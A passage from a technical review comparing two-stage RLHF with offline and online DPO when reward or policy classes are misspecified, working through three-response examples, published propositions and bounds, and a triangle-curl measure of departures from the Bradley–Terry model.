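In the three-response example, though, RLHF keeps most of its advantage when the assumptions hold only roughly. Suppose the reward model estimates the difference between good and bad responses as 0.5 instead of 1. At a beta of 0.1, the resulting policy's true regularized value is 0.887, only slightly below 0.890. But if the estimated difference is 0.3 or less, RLHF stays at the reference and the advantage disappears. RLHF also keeps some of its advantage when optimization is incomplete. If the policy stage stops when $y_1$ has a probability of 67%, the value is 0.729, still above DPO's 0.667.

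RLHF needs a reward model that can express something the policy cannot. If the reward model used the same features as the policy, the reward class would match the implicit reward class, and RLHF would return the reference policy, as DPO does.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan and colleagues describe the general pattern behind this example. Take a pair for which the true preference probability is $p$ and the policy's implicit rewards predict $q$. The average DPO loss per label is the cross-entropy between them, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ plus the entropy of $p$. The entropy does not depend on the policy. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of labels for the pair $y_i$ and $y_j$, minimizing the expected loss therefore gives

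$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F_\Pi}\ \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma(r^*_i-r^*_j)\,\Big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\Big).$$

DPO projects the true reward onto the implicit reward class, weighting the error on each pair of responses by the number of times that pair was labelled (their Proposition 1). The weights make no difference if the true reward is realizable and the comparisons connect all the responses. Under misspecification, reducing one error increases another, and the trade-off depends on the weights. Doubling every count doesn't change the solution, but labelling one kind of pair more often does, even with unlimited data.

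The effect can be large, and it can help. With the earlier rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a beta of 0.1, if 80% of the labels compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ and each other pair receives 10%, the imbalance breaks the tie in favour of $y_1$. With the same raters and policy class, DPO now produces $y_1$ more than 99% of the time, and its regularized value rises from 0.667 to 0.888, almost level with two-stage RLHF.

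*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sampling. It proves that a small shift towards a more uniform sampling distribution reduces a weighted average of the gaps between DPO's implicit rewards, while a small shift towards a more skewed one increases it. The theorem doesn't cover larger shifts, and because it concerns an average across responses, it doesn't predict what happens to any particular response.

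### When the labels push DPO the wrong way

The same imbalance can also make DPO worse than no training. Gopalan and colleagues show this in their Proposition 3 with the same policy class and a uniform reference, but with rewards of 1 for $y_1$, 2 for $y_2$ and 0 for $y_3$. Since $y_2$ is best, $\theta$ should be negative. A positive $\theta$ favours the second-best response, $y_1$, and makes $y_2$ less likely than it was under the reference. Expected reward is $(e^\theta+2e^{-\theta})/(1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta})$, which is below the reference's value of 1 exactly when $\theta$ is positive.

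Gopalan and colleagues require only that $n_{13}$ be much larger than the other counts. The derivative of the expected DPO loss gives the exact condition. With respect to $\beta\theta$, at $\theta=0$, it equals

$$2n_{12}\big(\tfrac12-\sigma(-1)\big)+n_{13}\big(\tfrac12-\sigma(1)\big)+n_{23}\big(\sigma(2)-\tfrac12\big) = 0.462\,n_{12}-0.231\,n_{13}+0.381\,n_{23}.$$

The loss in this example is strictly convex in $\theta$, so its minimum lies on the side where it first falls. DPO therefore moves the wrong way exactly when

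$$n_{13} > 2\,n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}.$$

Labels comparing $y_1$ with $y_2$ count twice as much because a change in $\theta$ moves those two responses in opposite directions. Labels comparing $y_2$ with $y_3$ count 1.65 times as much because raters are more decisive about that pair, preferring $y_2$ 88% of the time.

This way of finding the direction may not work for every type of policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the DPO loss is strongly convex for loglinear policies but not convex in general. For a neural network, the slope at the reference may not show where training ends.

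Equal counts do not satisfy the condition, and DPO then moves in the right direction, to $\theta\approx-0.43/\beta$. If the pairs $y_1,y_2$ and $y_2,y_3$ are equally common, comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_3$ must make up more than about 65% of all labels to cause a reversal. Two-stage RLHF approaches $-0.5/\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. The remaining difference arises because rewards of 1 and 2 are too large for logistic regression to approximate least squares.

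The table gives results at a beta of 1. RLHF moves further from the reference policy than its large-beta formula predicts, because the formula's approximation is poor at this distance.

| Method and labels | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 80% compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ | −0.49 | 50% | 1.19 |
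| DPO, 80% compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ | +0.31 | 24% | 0.91 |
| Two-stage RLHF, correct reward | −1.00 | 66% | 1.42 |

In the rows where one pair receives 80% of the labels, the other two pairs receive 10% each. The RLHF row is the same for all these datasets because an unrestricted reward model with unlimited labels recovers the rewards however unevenly the labels are distributed across pairs.

Most of this contrast remains when the dataset is finite. Suppose a dataset has 100 labels, of which 80 compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ and 10 compare each other pair. DPO then moves the wrong way in about 98% of such datasets, by a normal approximation. Two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model and a large beta moves the wrong way only when the estimated reward of $y_1$ exceeds that of $y_2$, which happens in a few per cent of them.

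The example still needs an explanation for its uneven counts. Gopalan and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, but then treat the counts as fixed. A uniform reference would make the three counts equal on average, and DPO would then improve on the reference. The reversal therefore requires data from another source, such as a public dataset of other models' responses or a labelling effort aimed at particular pairs. Developers often use such data, so the failure is plausible, but a small policy class alone does not produce it.

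A non-uniform reference can cause a slight reversal when the pairs are sampled from it. Suppose it produces $y_1$ and $y_3$ equally often and $y_2$ less often. DPO moves towards $y_1$ if the probability of $y_2$ is below about 12.1%. RLHF with a large $\beta$ does the same if that probability is below 11.1%, because shifting probability from $y_3$ to $y_1$ then gains more than the policy loses on $y_2$. The methods move in opposite directions only between those two thresholds, where both steps are smaller than $0.05/\beta$.

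### Is full coverage of responses enough?

Gopalan and colleagues use their example to argue that DPO can fail even when the reference policy covers every response. *Coverage* here means no policy in the class makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does. A uniform reference over three responses satisfies this with $C=3$.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that full coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO. To show necessity, they construct a reference policy that never produces one of three responses. The data then contain no information about that response, so a policy can fit the other two closely while giving the third some probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever return that policy.

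Song and colleagues' sufficiency theorem also assumes that DPO's implicit reward is close to the true reward on responses from the reference policy. If the mean squared error is $\varepsilon$, the gap in regularized value is of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Coverage only carries this accuracy over from the reference policy to the learned policy, so it can't replace the assumption.

With a misspecified policy class, that accuracy may be unattainable. For rewards of 1, 2 and 0, every policy in the class has a root-mean-square error of at least 1 in its reward differences. The upper bound on the gap in Song and colleagues' proof is then at least $3\times1=3$, although the rewards span only 2. The theorem still holds but gives no useful guarantee here. Gopalan and colleagues are right that coverage alone isn't enough, and their example doesn't contradict the theorem.

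Their example is also not the best evidence for the claim, because it combines a small policy class with badly unbalanced labels. Covering every response is not the same as covering every pair, so one could reasonably object that balanced labels would have prevented the reversal. The example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 avoids this objection. It has the same coverage and equal counts for every pair, and DPO still returns a policy worth 0.667 when the class contains one worth 0.890.

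If the learned rewards are bounded, Song and colleagues' theorem for two-stage RLHF requires weaker coverage, only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. It makes the same accuracy assumption, but about the reward model. In both three-response examples, a sufficiently rich reward class meets that assumption exactly, while no policy can meet the corresponding assumption for DPO.

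### Why online DPO need not close the gap

Online DPO doesn't depend on the counts in an old dataset, so it should help when unbalanced data cause the problem. In the reversal example, training starts from a uniform policy, which generates the three pairs equally often, and the policy moves in the right direction. Whether it then reaches the RLHF policy depends on how the online DPO loss relates to the regularized value.

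For a pair from the current policy with true reward difference $d^*$ and implicit difference $d$, the error that drives the update is $d^*-d$ in RLHF's policy stage and $\sigma(d^*)-\sigma(d)$ in online DPO. To first order,

$$\sigma(d^*)-\sigma(d)\approx\sigma'(d)\,(d^*-d).$$

The unwanted factor $\sigma'(d)$ reduces the influence of pairs that the policy already separates widely. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(d)$ would cancel the factor.

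The PILAF sampler does this. It is the work of Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, and it refines an earlier sampler by Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, which made DPO converge quadratically instead of linearly when gradients are exact. PILAF relies on the identity

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(d)} = 2+e^{d}+e^{-d}.$$

The constant term corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The exponential terms correspond to drawing one response from each of two other policies. One is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\beta}$ and exaggerates the changes training has made so far. The other is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}$ and partly undoes them. The sampler chooses between the two schemes at random, with probabilities that make the mixture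 exact. The practical version uses each scheme half the time and mixes the two models' scores token by token.

Theorem 2 of Shi and colleagues measures what remains after this correction. With PILAF pairs, the online DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$\frac{2\beta}{Z_\theta}\left\{-V(\pi_\theta)+\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\epsilon_{y,y'}\,(d^*-d)^2\big]\right\},$$

where $V$ is the regularized value, $Z_\theta$ acts as a step size, and the gradient treats $Z_\theta$ and the sampling distribution in the expectation as fixed. Without the second term, online DPO would climb the regularized value just as the policy stage of RLHF does. The second term comes from the curvature of $\sigma$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and no implicit difference is off by more than $\delta$, then

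$$|\epsilon_{y,y'}|\le\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\,\sigma'(R+\delta)}.$$

When the policy class contains the optimum, training can drive both $\delta$ and the error towards zero, but under misspecification $\delta$ cannot fall below some positive value. The bound's denominator also shrinks exponentially as the rewards grow, so the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful.

Feng and colleagues' gradient theorem has the same kind of second-order error. Their statistical guarantee rests on the further assumption that some policy in the class has an implicit reward exactly equal to the true reward, so it doesn't apply when the policy class is too small.

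Shi and colleagues' Proposition 4 shows that the error can be large enough to cancel any benefit from online sampling. The proof uses the same three responses, but with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, a beta of 1, and $\theta$ confined to values between −2 and 2. Two-stage RLHF converges to one end of this range, where it produces one good response 87% of the time and has a regularized value of 9.93. DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8. Online DPO with PILAF also converges to the reference policy, which Shi and colleagues establish by computing the gradients numerically.

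The example is simple enough to check by hand. With a reward difference of 12, raters almost never choose the bad response. Setting that probability to zero makes the gradient of the online loss proportional to

$$\sinh\theta\,(2\cosh\theta-1),$$

which has the same sign as $\theta$. Gradient descent therefore returns to $\theta=0$ from either side. Plain online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, does the same.

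The cause is that preference probabilities saturate. Raters choose the better response 95% of the time when the reward difference is 3 and practically always when it is 12, so increasing the difference beyond 3 barely changes the probabilities. At the reference policy, a true difference of $r$ has the same effect on the DPO gradient as a difference of $2\tanh(r/2)$, which never exceeds 2, would have if $\sigma$ were a straight line. A difference of 12 therefore has only a sixth of the effect it would have with a linear $\sigma$, which means $\epsilon\approx-0.83$. The theorem's bound would allow errors in the tens of billions here, so it indicates a possible problem but is too loose to estimate its size.

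This gives a condition for online DPO to leave the reference. In the symmetric example, RLHF leaves the reference when beta is below $r/3$, but online DPO does so only when beta is below $\tfrac23\tanh(r/2)$. The two thresholds are nearly equal when $r$ is small, and the gap between them widens as $r$ grows. When beta is 1, RLHF leaves the reference once $r$ exceeds 3, while online DPO never leaves it, however bad the third response is.

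Under the same condition, Proposition 4 depends heavily on the choice of rewards and beta. For the original rewards of 1, 1 and 0, online DPO's threshold is about 0.31, so the uniform policy is unstable at a beta of 0.1. Once sampling noise disturbs that policy, online DPO with PILAF moves to $\theta\approx\pm10$, which is practically the RLHF policy, with a value of 0.890. For rewards of 1, 2 and 0 at a beta of 1, online DPO with PILAF reaches $\theta\approx-0.73$ and an expected reward of 1.30, between the 1.17 of DPO with equal counts and the 1.42 of two-stage RLHF. Online sampling can thus close the gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged, even within one small policy class.

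Experiments with language models are consistent with the view that online sampling often helps. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO when they changed only the training data and kept the loss and all hyperparameters fixed. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using a separate reward model in place of human raters. In fully online training, the PILAF sampling method reached a regularized value of −6.42, against −7.11 for plain online sampling, with about the same reward and a smaller KL divergence. Neither result conflicts with Proposition 4, which is only a claim that online sampling fails in some environment. Feng and colleagues compared PILAF only with other ways of sampling pairs for DPO, so we cannot tell from their scores how much of the gap to two-stage RLHF remained.

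Shi and colleagues tested that gap on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large, using prompts from a dataset of safety preferences. They froze the first half of the layers to shrink the policy class, and they gave RLHF the same reward model that scored the final policies. RLHF outperformed online DPO, as the propositions predict. But RLHF also gained a clear advantage when they trained the full network and scaled up the rewards, an advantage they attribute to the error term in Theorem 2. The frozen layers may therefore account for only part of the gap in the restricted model. The experiment also does not show that the full network could represent the best policy or that the frozen one could not.

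## What goes wrong for two-stage RLHF when the reward class is too small?

Suppose the policy class contains the best regularized policy, but the reward class does not contain the true reward. With unlimited data, DPO finds that policy because the true reward is among its implicit rewards. Two-stage RLHF learns a wrong reward, which its policy stage then optimizes perfectly.

### A reward model that learns nothing

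Shi and colleagues prove that this can make RLHF perform much worse (their Proposition 5). They reuse the three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference, but move the restriction from the policy to the reward model. The policy can now be any distribution over the responses. The reward model is linear and must score $y_3$ exactly halfway between $y_1$ and $y_2$. A model that scores responses in proportion to their length would have this restriction if $y_1$ were short, $y_2$ long and $y_3$ halfway between them.

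The reward model now has the conflict that DPO had before, and its best fit gives all three responses the same score. With a constant reward, moving away from the reference policy gains nothing, so RLHF returns the reference policy at any beta, with a regularized value of 0.667. DPO learns every reward difference correctly and, at a beta of 0.1, reaches the best possible value, 0.959.

In the previous section, the two methods agreed once beta reached one third. Here the gap between them never reaches zero. It is 0.293 at a beta of 0.1, 0.163 at 0.5 and 0.022 at 5. The gap remains because the policy can lower the probability of $y_3$ alone, even very close to the reference, and no linear reward produces that change.

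Proposition 5 also states that RLHF never beats DPO in this setting. Like the reverse claim in Proposition 3, this is true almost by definition, because DPO returns the best of all policies.

A reward model that is too restricted can also make the policy worse than the reference. Suppose $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and 80% of the labels compare $y_1$ with $y_3$, while each of the other two pairs gets 10%. The linear reward model then fits scores of about 0.31, −0.31 and 0, which rank the best response, $y_2$, last. At a beta of 0.1, RLHF produces $y_2$ 0.2% of the time, down from 33% under the reference, and its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.96. DPO with an unrestricted policy fits all three pairs exactly, so the label counts don't matter, and its expected reward is almost 2. This reversal affects whichever method has to fit the labels with the restricted class,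 although Gopalan and colleagues presented it as a failure of DPO.

### A constant error against a shrinking one

Nika and colleagues compare the methods on finite datasets, for linear rewards and loglinear policies. They assume that some reward in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every prompt and response. Their Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 then state that, with high probability,

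$$G(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le D + \tilde O\!\left(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\tfrac{d_R}{n}}\right) + 2\varepsilon,$$

$$G(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le D + O\!\left(\tfrac{\Lambda_P d_P}{\beta n}\right) + \min\Big\{2\varepsilon,\ O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)\big)\Big\}.$$

$G$ is the gap in unregularized value. $D$, which varies by policy, is the difference between that gap and the regularized one, so the other terms bound the regularized gap. The middle term in each line is estimation error, which depends on the number of comparisons $n$, the number of reward or policy features $d$, and a factor $\Lambda$ that grows when the comparisons cover those features poorly.

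The last term in each line is the bias. For RLHF it is $2\varepsilon$ because the proof replaces the true reward with its approximation twice, once in the value of the best policy and once in the value of the learned one, and each replacement adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$. DPO has an alternative bias term that depends on how far the best regularized policy $\pi^*$ is from its best loglinear approximation $\pi_{\theta^*}$.

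DPO's bias term is multiplied by beta. If beta shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and the KL divergence stays bounded, DPO's bias and estimation error both fall towards zero as data accumulate. Nika and colleagues conclude in their abstract that RLHF incurs a constant additional error, while DPO's gap decays if beta is tuned accordingly.

The theorems don't support that conclusion, because both are upper bounds and neither shows that RLHF must incur a loss of $2\varepsilon$. In the example with the constant reward, $\varepsilon$ is one half, so the bias term equals 1, the entire range of the rewards, but the actual gap in unregularized value is one third.

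The two bias terms also differ partly because of how the proofs are written. For any policy, the regularized gap is exactly $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence to $\pi^*$. Nika and colleagues use this identity only for DPO. Applied to RLHF, it gives a regularized gap of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\|\pi^*)$, so RLHF's bias would vanish in the same way if we assumed that this divergence stays bounded.

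The divergence generally grows as $\beta$ falls, because $\pi^*$ concentrates on the best response and a policy class with limited weights cannot concentrate as much. For example, the network from the first section cannot give response A more than 70% probability. For this network, with a reward difference of 1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, the table shows the term that was supposed to shrink.

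| Comparisons | Beta, set to $1/\sqrt n$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ from the 70% policy to $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The term rises towards 0.3, the expected reward the network loses by producing B 30% of the time. The constant hidden in the $O$ is also large. In the proof, it equals the number of possible responses times $e^{2B}$, where $B$ is the limit on the policy's weights.

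The argument still fails without the limit on the weights. Suppose the policy in the three-response example is loglinear again, with unlimited weights. For small beta, the KL divergence from the best loglinear policy to $\pi^*$ is then bounded, at about $\log 2$. But DPO instead converges to the policy that best predicts the labels. That policy is the reference, and its gap in expected reward is one third at every beta.

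Nika and colleagues assume at the start of their discussion, though not in the proof, that the policy class contains $\pi^*$. In that case, the KL divergence is zero and DPO has no bias to remove by tuning, as in Proposition 5.

Theorem 6.1 has a related weakness, because its proof uses an estimation bound from the realizable case, where maximum likelihood converges to the true reward. A misspecified reward model converges to the reward that best predicts the labels, which can be much further from the truth than the closest member of the class. Suppose the true rewards of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 0.2, 1 and 0, and the reward model is linear with scores between 0 and 1. Suppose also that 90% of labels compare $y_1$ with $y_3$, and 5% compare each of the other two pairs. The closest reward in the class is never off by more than a third, so the bias term is 0.67. But the fitted reward ranks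 $y_1$ first, and at a beta of 0.01 RLHF produces $y_1$ 99% of the time and loses about 0.8. The bias therefore depends on which pairs people labelled as well as on the mismatch $\varepsilon$.

### How much a reward error costs

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner that chooses a policy in each round, samples one response and observes a noisy numerical reward. Its reward class misses the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ at any point. The learner fits a reward by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which includes $\varepsilon$ itself. It then samples from the policy that is optimal for this optimistic reward. Theorem 5.1 bounds the regularized gap summed over $T$ rounds by

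$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[d\,\log(NT/\delta) + T\varepsilon^2\Big]\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of functions in the reward class, $d$ measures how hard the class is to explore, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term grows slowly, so the average regret per round approaches a multiple of $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. This bound is quadratic in the reward error, whereas Nika and colleagues' bound is linear.

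The square comes from the KL penalty. The policy stage turns a reward into a policy smoothly, so a small error in the reward shifts the policy slightly. The shift costs little because the value is flat around its maximum. To make this exact, let $\Delta$ be the error in the learned reward. The KL divergence from the learned policy to $\pi^*$ is at most $1/(2\beta^2)$ times the largest variance of $\Delta$ under any policy on the path between them. If $|\Delta|\le\varepsilon$, that variance is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying by beta gives

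$$\text{regularized gap} \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

This step also applies to two-stage RLHF if the policy class contains the optimal policy for the learned reward. In the three-response example, where the learned reward is constant and $\varepsilon$ is one half, the two bounds compare with the actual loss as follows.

| Beta | Actual regularized gap | Squared bound, $\varepsilon^2/2\beta$ | Linear bound, $2\varepsilon$ |
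|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.293 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 1 |

The squared bound is smaller than the linear bound whenever $\varepsilon < 4\beta$, and much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. For example, if a reward model estimates the reward difference between A and B as 0.9 instead of 1, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 0.5$, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The linear bound on the loss is then 0.1 and the squared bound is 0.0025, while the true loss is 0.0012.

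A slightly wrong reward model does little harm under a strong KL penalty. Lowering beta, which Nika and colleagues recommend for DPO, makes the squared bound worse for RLHF.

Hong and colleagues prove only an upper bound, and they do not study DPO. Their learner receives rewards rather than comparisons and is given $\varepsilon$ in advance, although they sketch a way to try several values. When an episode consists of $H$ successive decisions, each with its own reward and KL penalty, the error term in their bound grows with $H^3$, which would be very large if every token counted as a decision. Their most worrying assumption in practice is probably that the reward is nearly right everywhere. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and badly wrong on a few strange ones, and they leave the case of such heavy-tailed errors open.

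### When is the reward model the weaker one?

In this setting, the implicit reward class contains the true reward, but the reward class does not. Proposition 5 therefore describes a reward model that is weaker than the policy in a way that matters for the task.

Developers can make the reward class too small by using a much smaller network for the reward model than for the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or by training only the reward model's last layers. Since the implicit reward class contains the true reward, they could fix this by using a second copy of the policy network as the reward model and scoring responses by their log-ratio to the reference. Two-stage RLHF would then return the same policy as DPO. Enlarging the reward model makes training more expensive but doesn't change the size of the deployed model. When the policy class is too small, developers need a larger deployed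 model or a method other than DPO.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to fail before the reward model when the two networks are the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so each token's probability has to reflect the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by how likely each is under the reference policy. They argue that this function is harder to represent, which explains why small reward models often work acceptably while small policies do not. This is a plausibility argument, since a function that is harder for one architecture may be easy for another.

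They tested this case on GPT-2-large. They weakened the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer, and trained the policy in full. DPO then outperformed RLHF, as Proposition 5 predicts. However, the experiment used online DPO, which received exact preference probabilities for its own responses, computed from the same model that supplied the true reward in the final evaluation. The reward model in RLHF learned from an existing set of safety labels. RLHF might have lost under those conditions even with a full-capacity reward model.

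### When both classes are wrong

Most real training probably has some error in both classes. If the two classes are equal, the methods return the same policy, as shown earlier. If they are unequal, Shi and colleagues prove that either method can outperform the other, whether the reward class is smaller (Proposition 8) or larger (Proposition 9). Each proof consists of two examples, and all four examples use true rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

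In the first example for Proposition 8, the reward model is linear and the policy class contains every distribution except $\pi^*$. RLHF stays at 0.667, while DPO gets arbitrarily close to 0.959. Removing a single policy makes the class misspecified only technically, and it leaves DPO without an exact optimum. But the result is the same under a more natural restriction, which requires the policy to give every response a probability of at least 0.1% and limits the reward model's weights to match. This restriction also excludes $\pi^*$, and DPO still achieves 0.959.

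In the second example, RLHF does better than DPO even though its reward is wrong. The reward class has a single member, which gives $y_1$ a reward of 0.1, $y_2$ a reward of −0.1 and $y_3$ a reward of 0, so RLHF learns this reward whatever the labels are. It ranks $y_2$ last, although $y_2$ is as good as $y_1$. The resulting policy still produces $y_1$ 67% of the time and has a value of 0.729. DPO uses the loglinear policy class and returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.667.

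RLHF wins here because DPO returns the reference policy, which has the lowest regularized value of any policy in that class at a beta of 0.1. RLHF would therefore have beaten DPO with any non-constant reward that the class can express. If the reward class also contained the constant reward, maximum likelihood would select it and the two methods would tie. If the true reward of $y_2$ were 2, the same fixed reward would give RLHF an expected reward of 0.85, against 1.97 for DPO with equal label counts.

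This example also conflicts with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that better reward learning yields higher value. The fixed reward predicts the raters' choices worse than a constant does, but it leads to a better policy. The conclusion is therefore false if "better" means more accurate on the labels, and it becomes circular if "better" means leading to a better policy.

For Proposition 9, Shi and colleagues give the reward model every reward that the loglinear policy can express, plus an extra one that assigns 2, 2 and 0. The extra reward exaggerates the true reward but fits the labels best, so RLHF learns it. The exaggeration is harmless at a beta of 0.1, where RLHF reaches 0.890 and DPO stays at 0.667.

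Restricting the policy class to policies with $\theta\ge10$ makes DPO outperform RLHF instead. DPO stops at $\theta=10$, while RLHF continues to about $\theta=20$, where the value is lower by roughly 0.0000045. This difference is enough for a proof but too small to notice in practice.

Without the restriction, a larger reversal occurs when the classes stay the same and beta rises to 0.5. RLHF with the correct reward would move away from the reference policy only if beta were below one third, but the exaggerated reward raises that threshold to two thirds. RLHF therefore does move away, and it produces one good response 97% of the time. Its regularized value is 0.488, below DPO's 0.667. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the policy stage as halving beta, so RLHF ends up with a KL divergence that the true reward does not justify.

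Any real reward model that can represent rewards of 2, 2 and 0 can also represent 1, 1 and 0 by halving its outputs. Exaggerated scores are still realistic, because a reward model trained for too long on one label per pair will inflate the differences between its scores.

These examples show that neither RLHF nor DPO is always better when both classes are misspecified, but they don't show which is better more often. Shi and colleagues found that RLHF did worse than DPO in a GPT-2 experiment with a frozen reward model and a partly frozen policy, and they attribute this to the weakness of that particular reward model. Liu and colleagues also conclude from the literature that the ranking depends on expressiveness, data and misspecification.

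### Fresh labels for one side only

Online DPO can beat both two-stage RLHF and offline DPO even when the two classes are equal and both misspecified. Shi and colleagues show this numerically in Proposition 7, using the three responses with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$, and $\theta$ between −2 and 2. Positive values of $\theta$ favour $y_1$, the best response.

In the offline data, each pair is equally common. Raters almost always prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, which favors a lower $\theta$, because raising $\theta$ makes $y_2$ rarer than $y_3$. Offline DPO and RLHF both settle at $\theta\approx0.76$, with a regularized value of 15.6. In online DPO, the policy generates the pairs. As it puts more probability on $y_1$, it produces $y_2$ less often, so comparisons of $y_2$ with $y_3$ become rare and have less effect on $\theta$. Training continues to $\theta=2$, where the value is 20.3.

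The effect also appears with less extreme rewards. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a beta of 1, offline DPO with equal counts has a regularized value of 1.109, as does two-stage RLHF with a linear reward model. Online DPO with PILAF sampling reaches 1.146, close to the 1.154 of the best policy in the class.

A misspecified model must make errors on some responses, and the training pairs determine which ones. Online sampling moves the errors to responses that the policy rarely produces, where they do little damage. Shi and colleagues show that a separate reward model should also be most accurate on pairs from the final policy, provided the policy class can express every reward in the reward class.

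But online DPO also gets something that RLHF is denied in this comparison, namely new labels on the current policy's responses. Two-stage RLHF can use such labels as well. After each policy stage, developers can collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and optimize again. In the example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, suppose they refit the reward model each time on pairs from the latest policy alone, with unlimited labels:

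| Round | $\theta$ | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model, pairs from the reference | 0.76 | 15.6 |
| Second, pairs from the first policy | 1.69 | 19.5 |
| Third, pairs from the second policy | 2.00 | 20.3 |

After three rounds, RLHF has the same policy as online DPO, as we would expect from the equivalence for equal classes. If a policy's implicit reward is the best fit to comparisons of its own responses, neither refitting the reward model nor taking another step of online DPO changes the policy.

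Shi and colleagues' Proposition 7 compares online DPO with an RLHF pipeline that never updates its reward model. It is therefore evidence for collecting labels during training, under either method. A fair test of online DPO against RLHF would give both methods the same number of labels on responses from their current policies.

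## What if human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model?

In the failures described so far, a true reward existed, and some larger or better-matched model could have represented it. If raters' preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, no reward function predicts them correctly, so some error remains however large the network is.

### The sum around a triangle

Fix a prompt and write $f^*(y,y')$ for the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model these log-odds are differences of rewards, so around any three responses they cancel:

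$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)=0.$$

Real log-odds need not cancel. Wills and colleagues measure the failure by the *triangle-curl*, the average square of this sum:

$$\mathcal I(f^*)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

The three responses are independent draws from the distribution used to sample the pairs. By Theorem 7, the triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The cancellation above proves one direction. For the other, suppose the sum is zero for $y$, $y'$ and any third response $u$. Then $f^*(y,y')=f^*(y,u)-f^*(y',u)$. Averaging over $u$ gives $f^*(y,y')=s^*(y)-s^*(y')$, where $s^*(y)=\mathbb E_u[f^*(y,u)]$, so a single score reproduces every preference. The theorem requires log-odds with a finite mean square, which rules out pairs on which raters always agree.

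Three equally likely responses can form a cycle in which raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. For three independent draws, the log-odds around the triangle sum to 3 or −3 if the draws are all different, which happens with probability 2/9, and to zero otherwise. The triangle-curl is the mean of the squared sum, which is $9\times 2/9=2$.

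Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. In the first section's example, raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle sum to $1+1-1=1$, and the triangle-curl is about 0.22. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward can generate a set of preferences exactly when they are transitive, provided no particular formula is assumed for turning rewards into probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C.

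### How large the remaining error is

*Excess logistic risk* is the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference probability. Write $\Delta_s$ for the differences of a score $s$. Theorem 9 of Wills and colleagues states that, for any class $\mathcal S$ of scores,

$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\text{excess risk}\ \le\ \frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac1{24}\,\mathcal I(f^*).$$

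A richer class shrinks the first term but not the second. The factor 1/24 arises because the curvature of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds adds at most $e^2/8$ to the risk, and the closest score differences have a mean squared error of $\mathcal I/3$. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess risk is also at least $\delta^2\,\mathcal I/6$.

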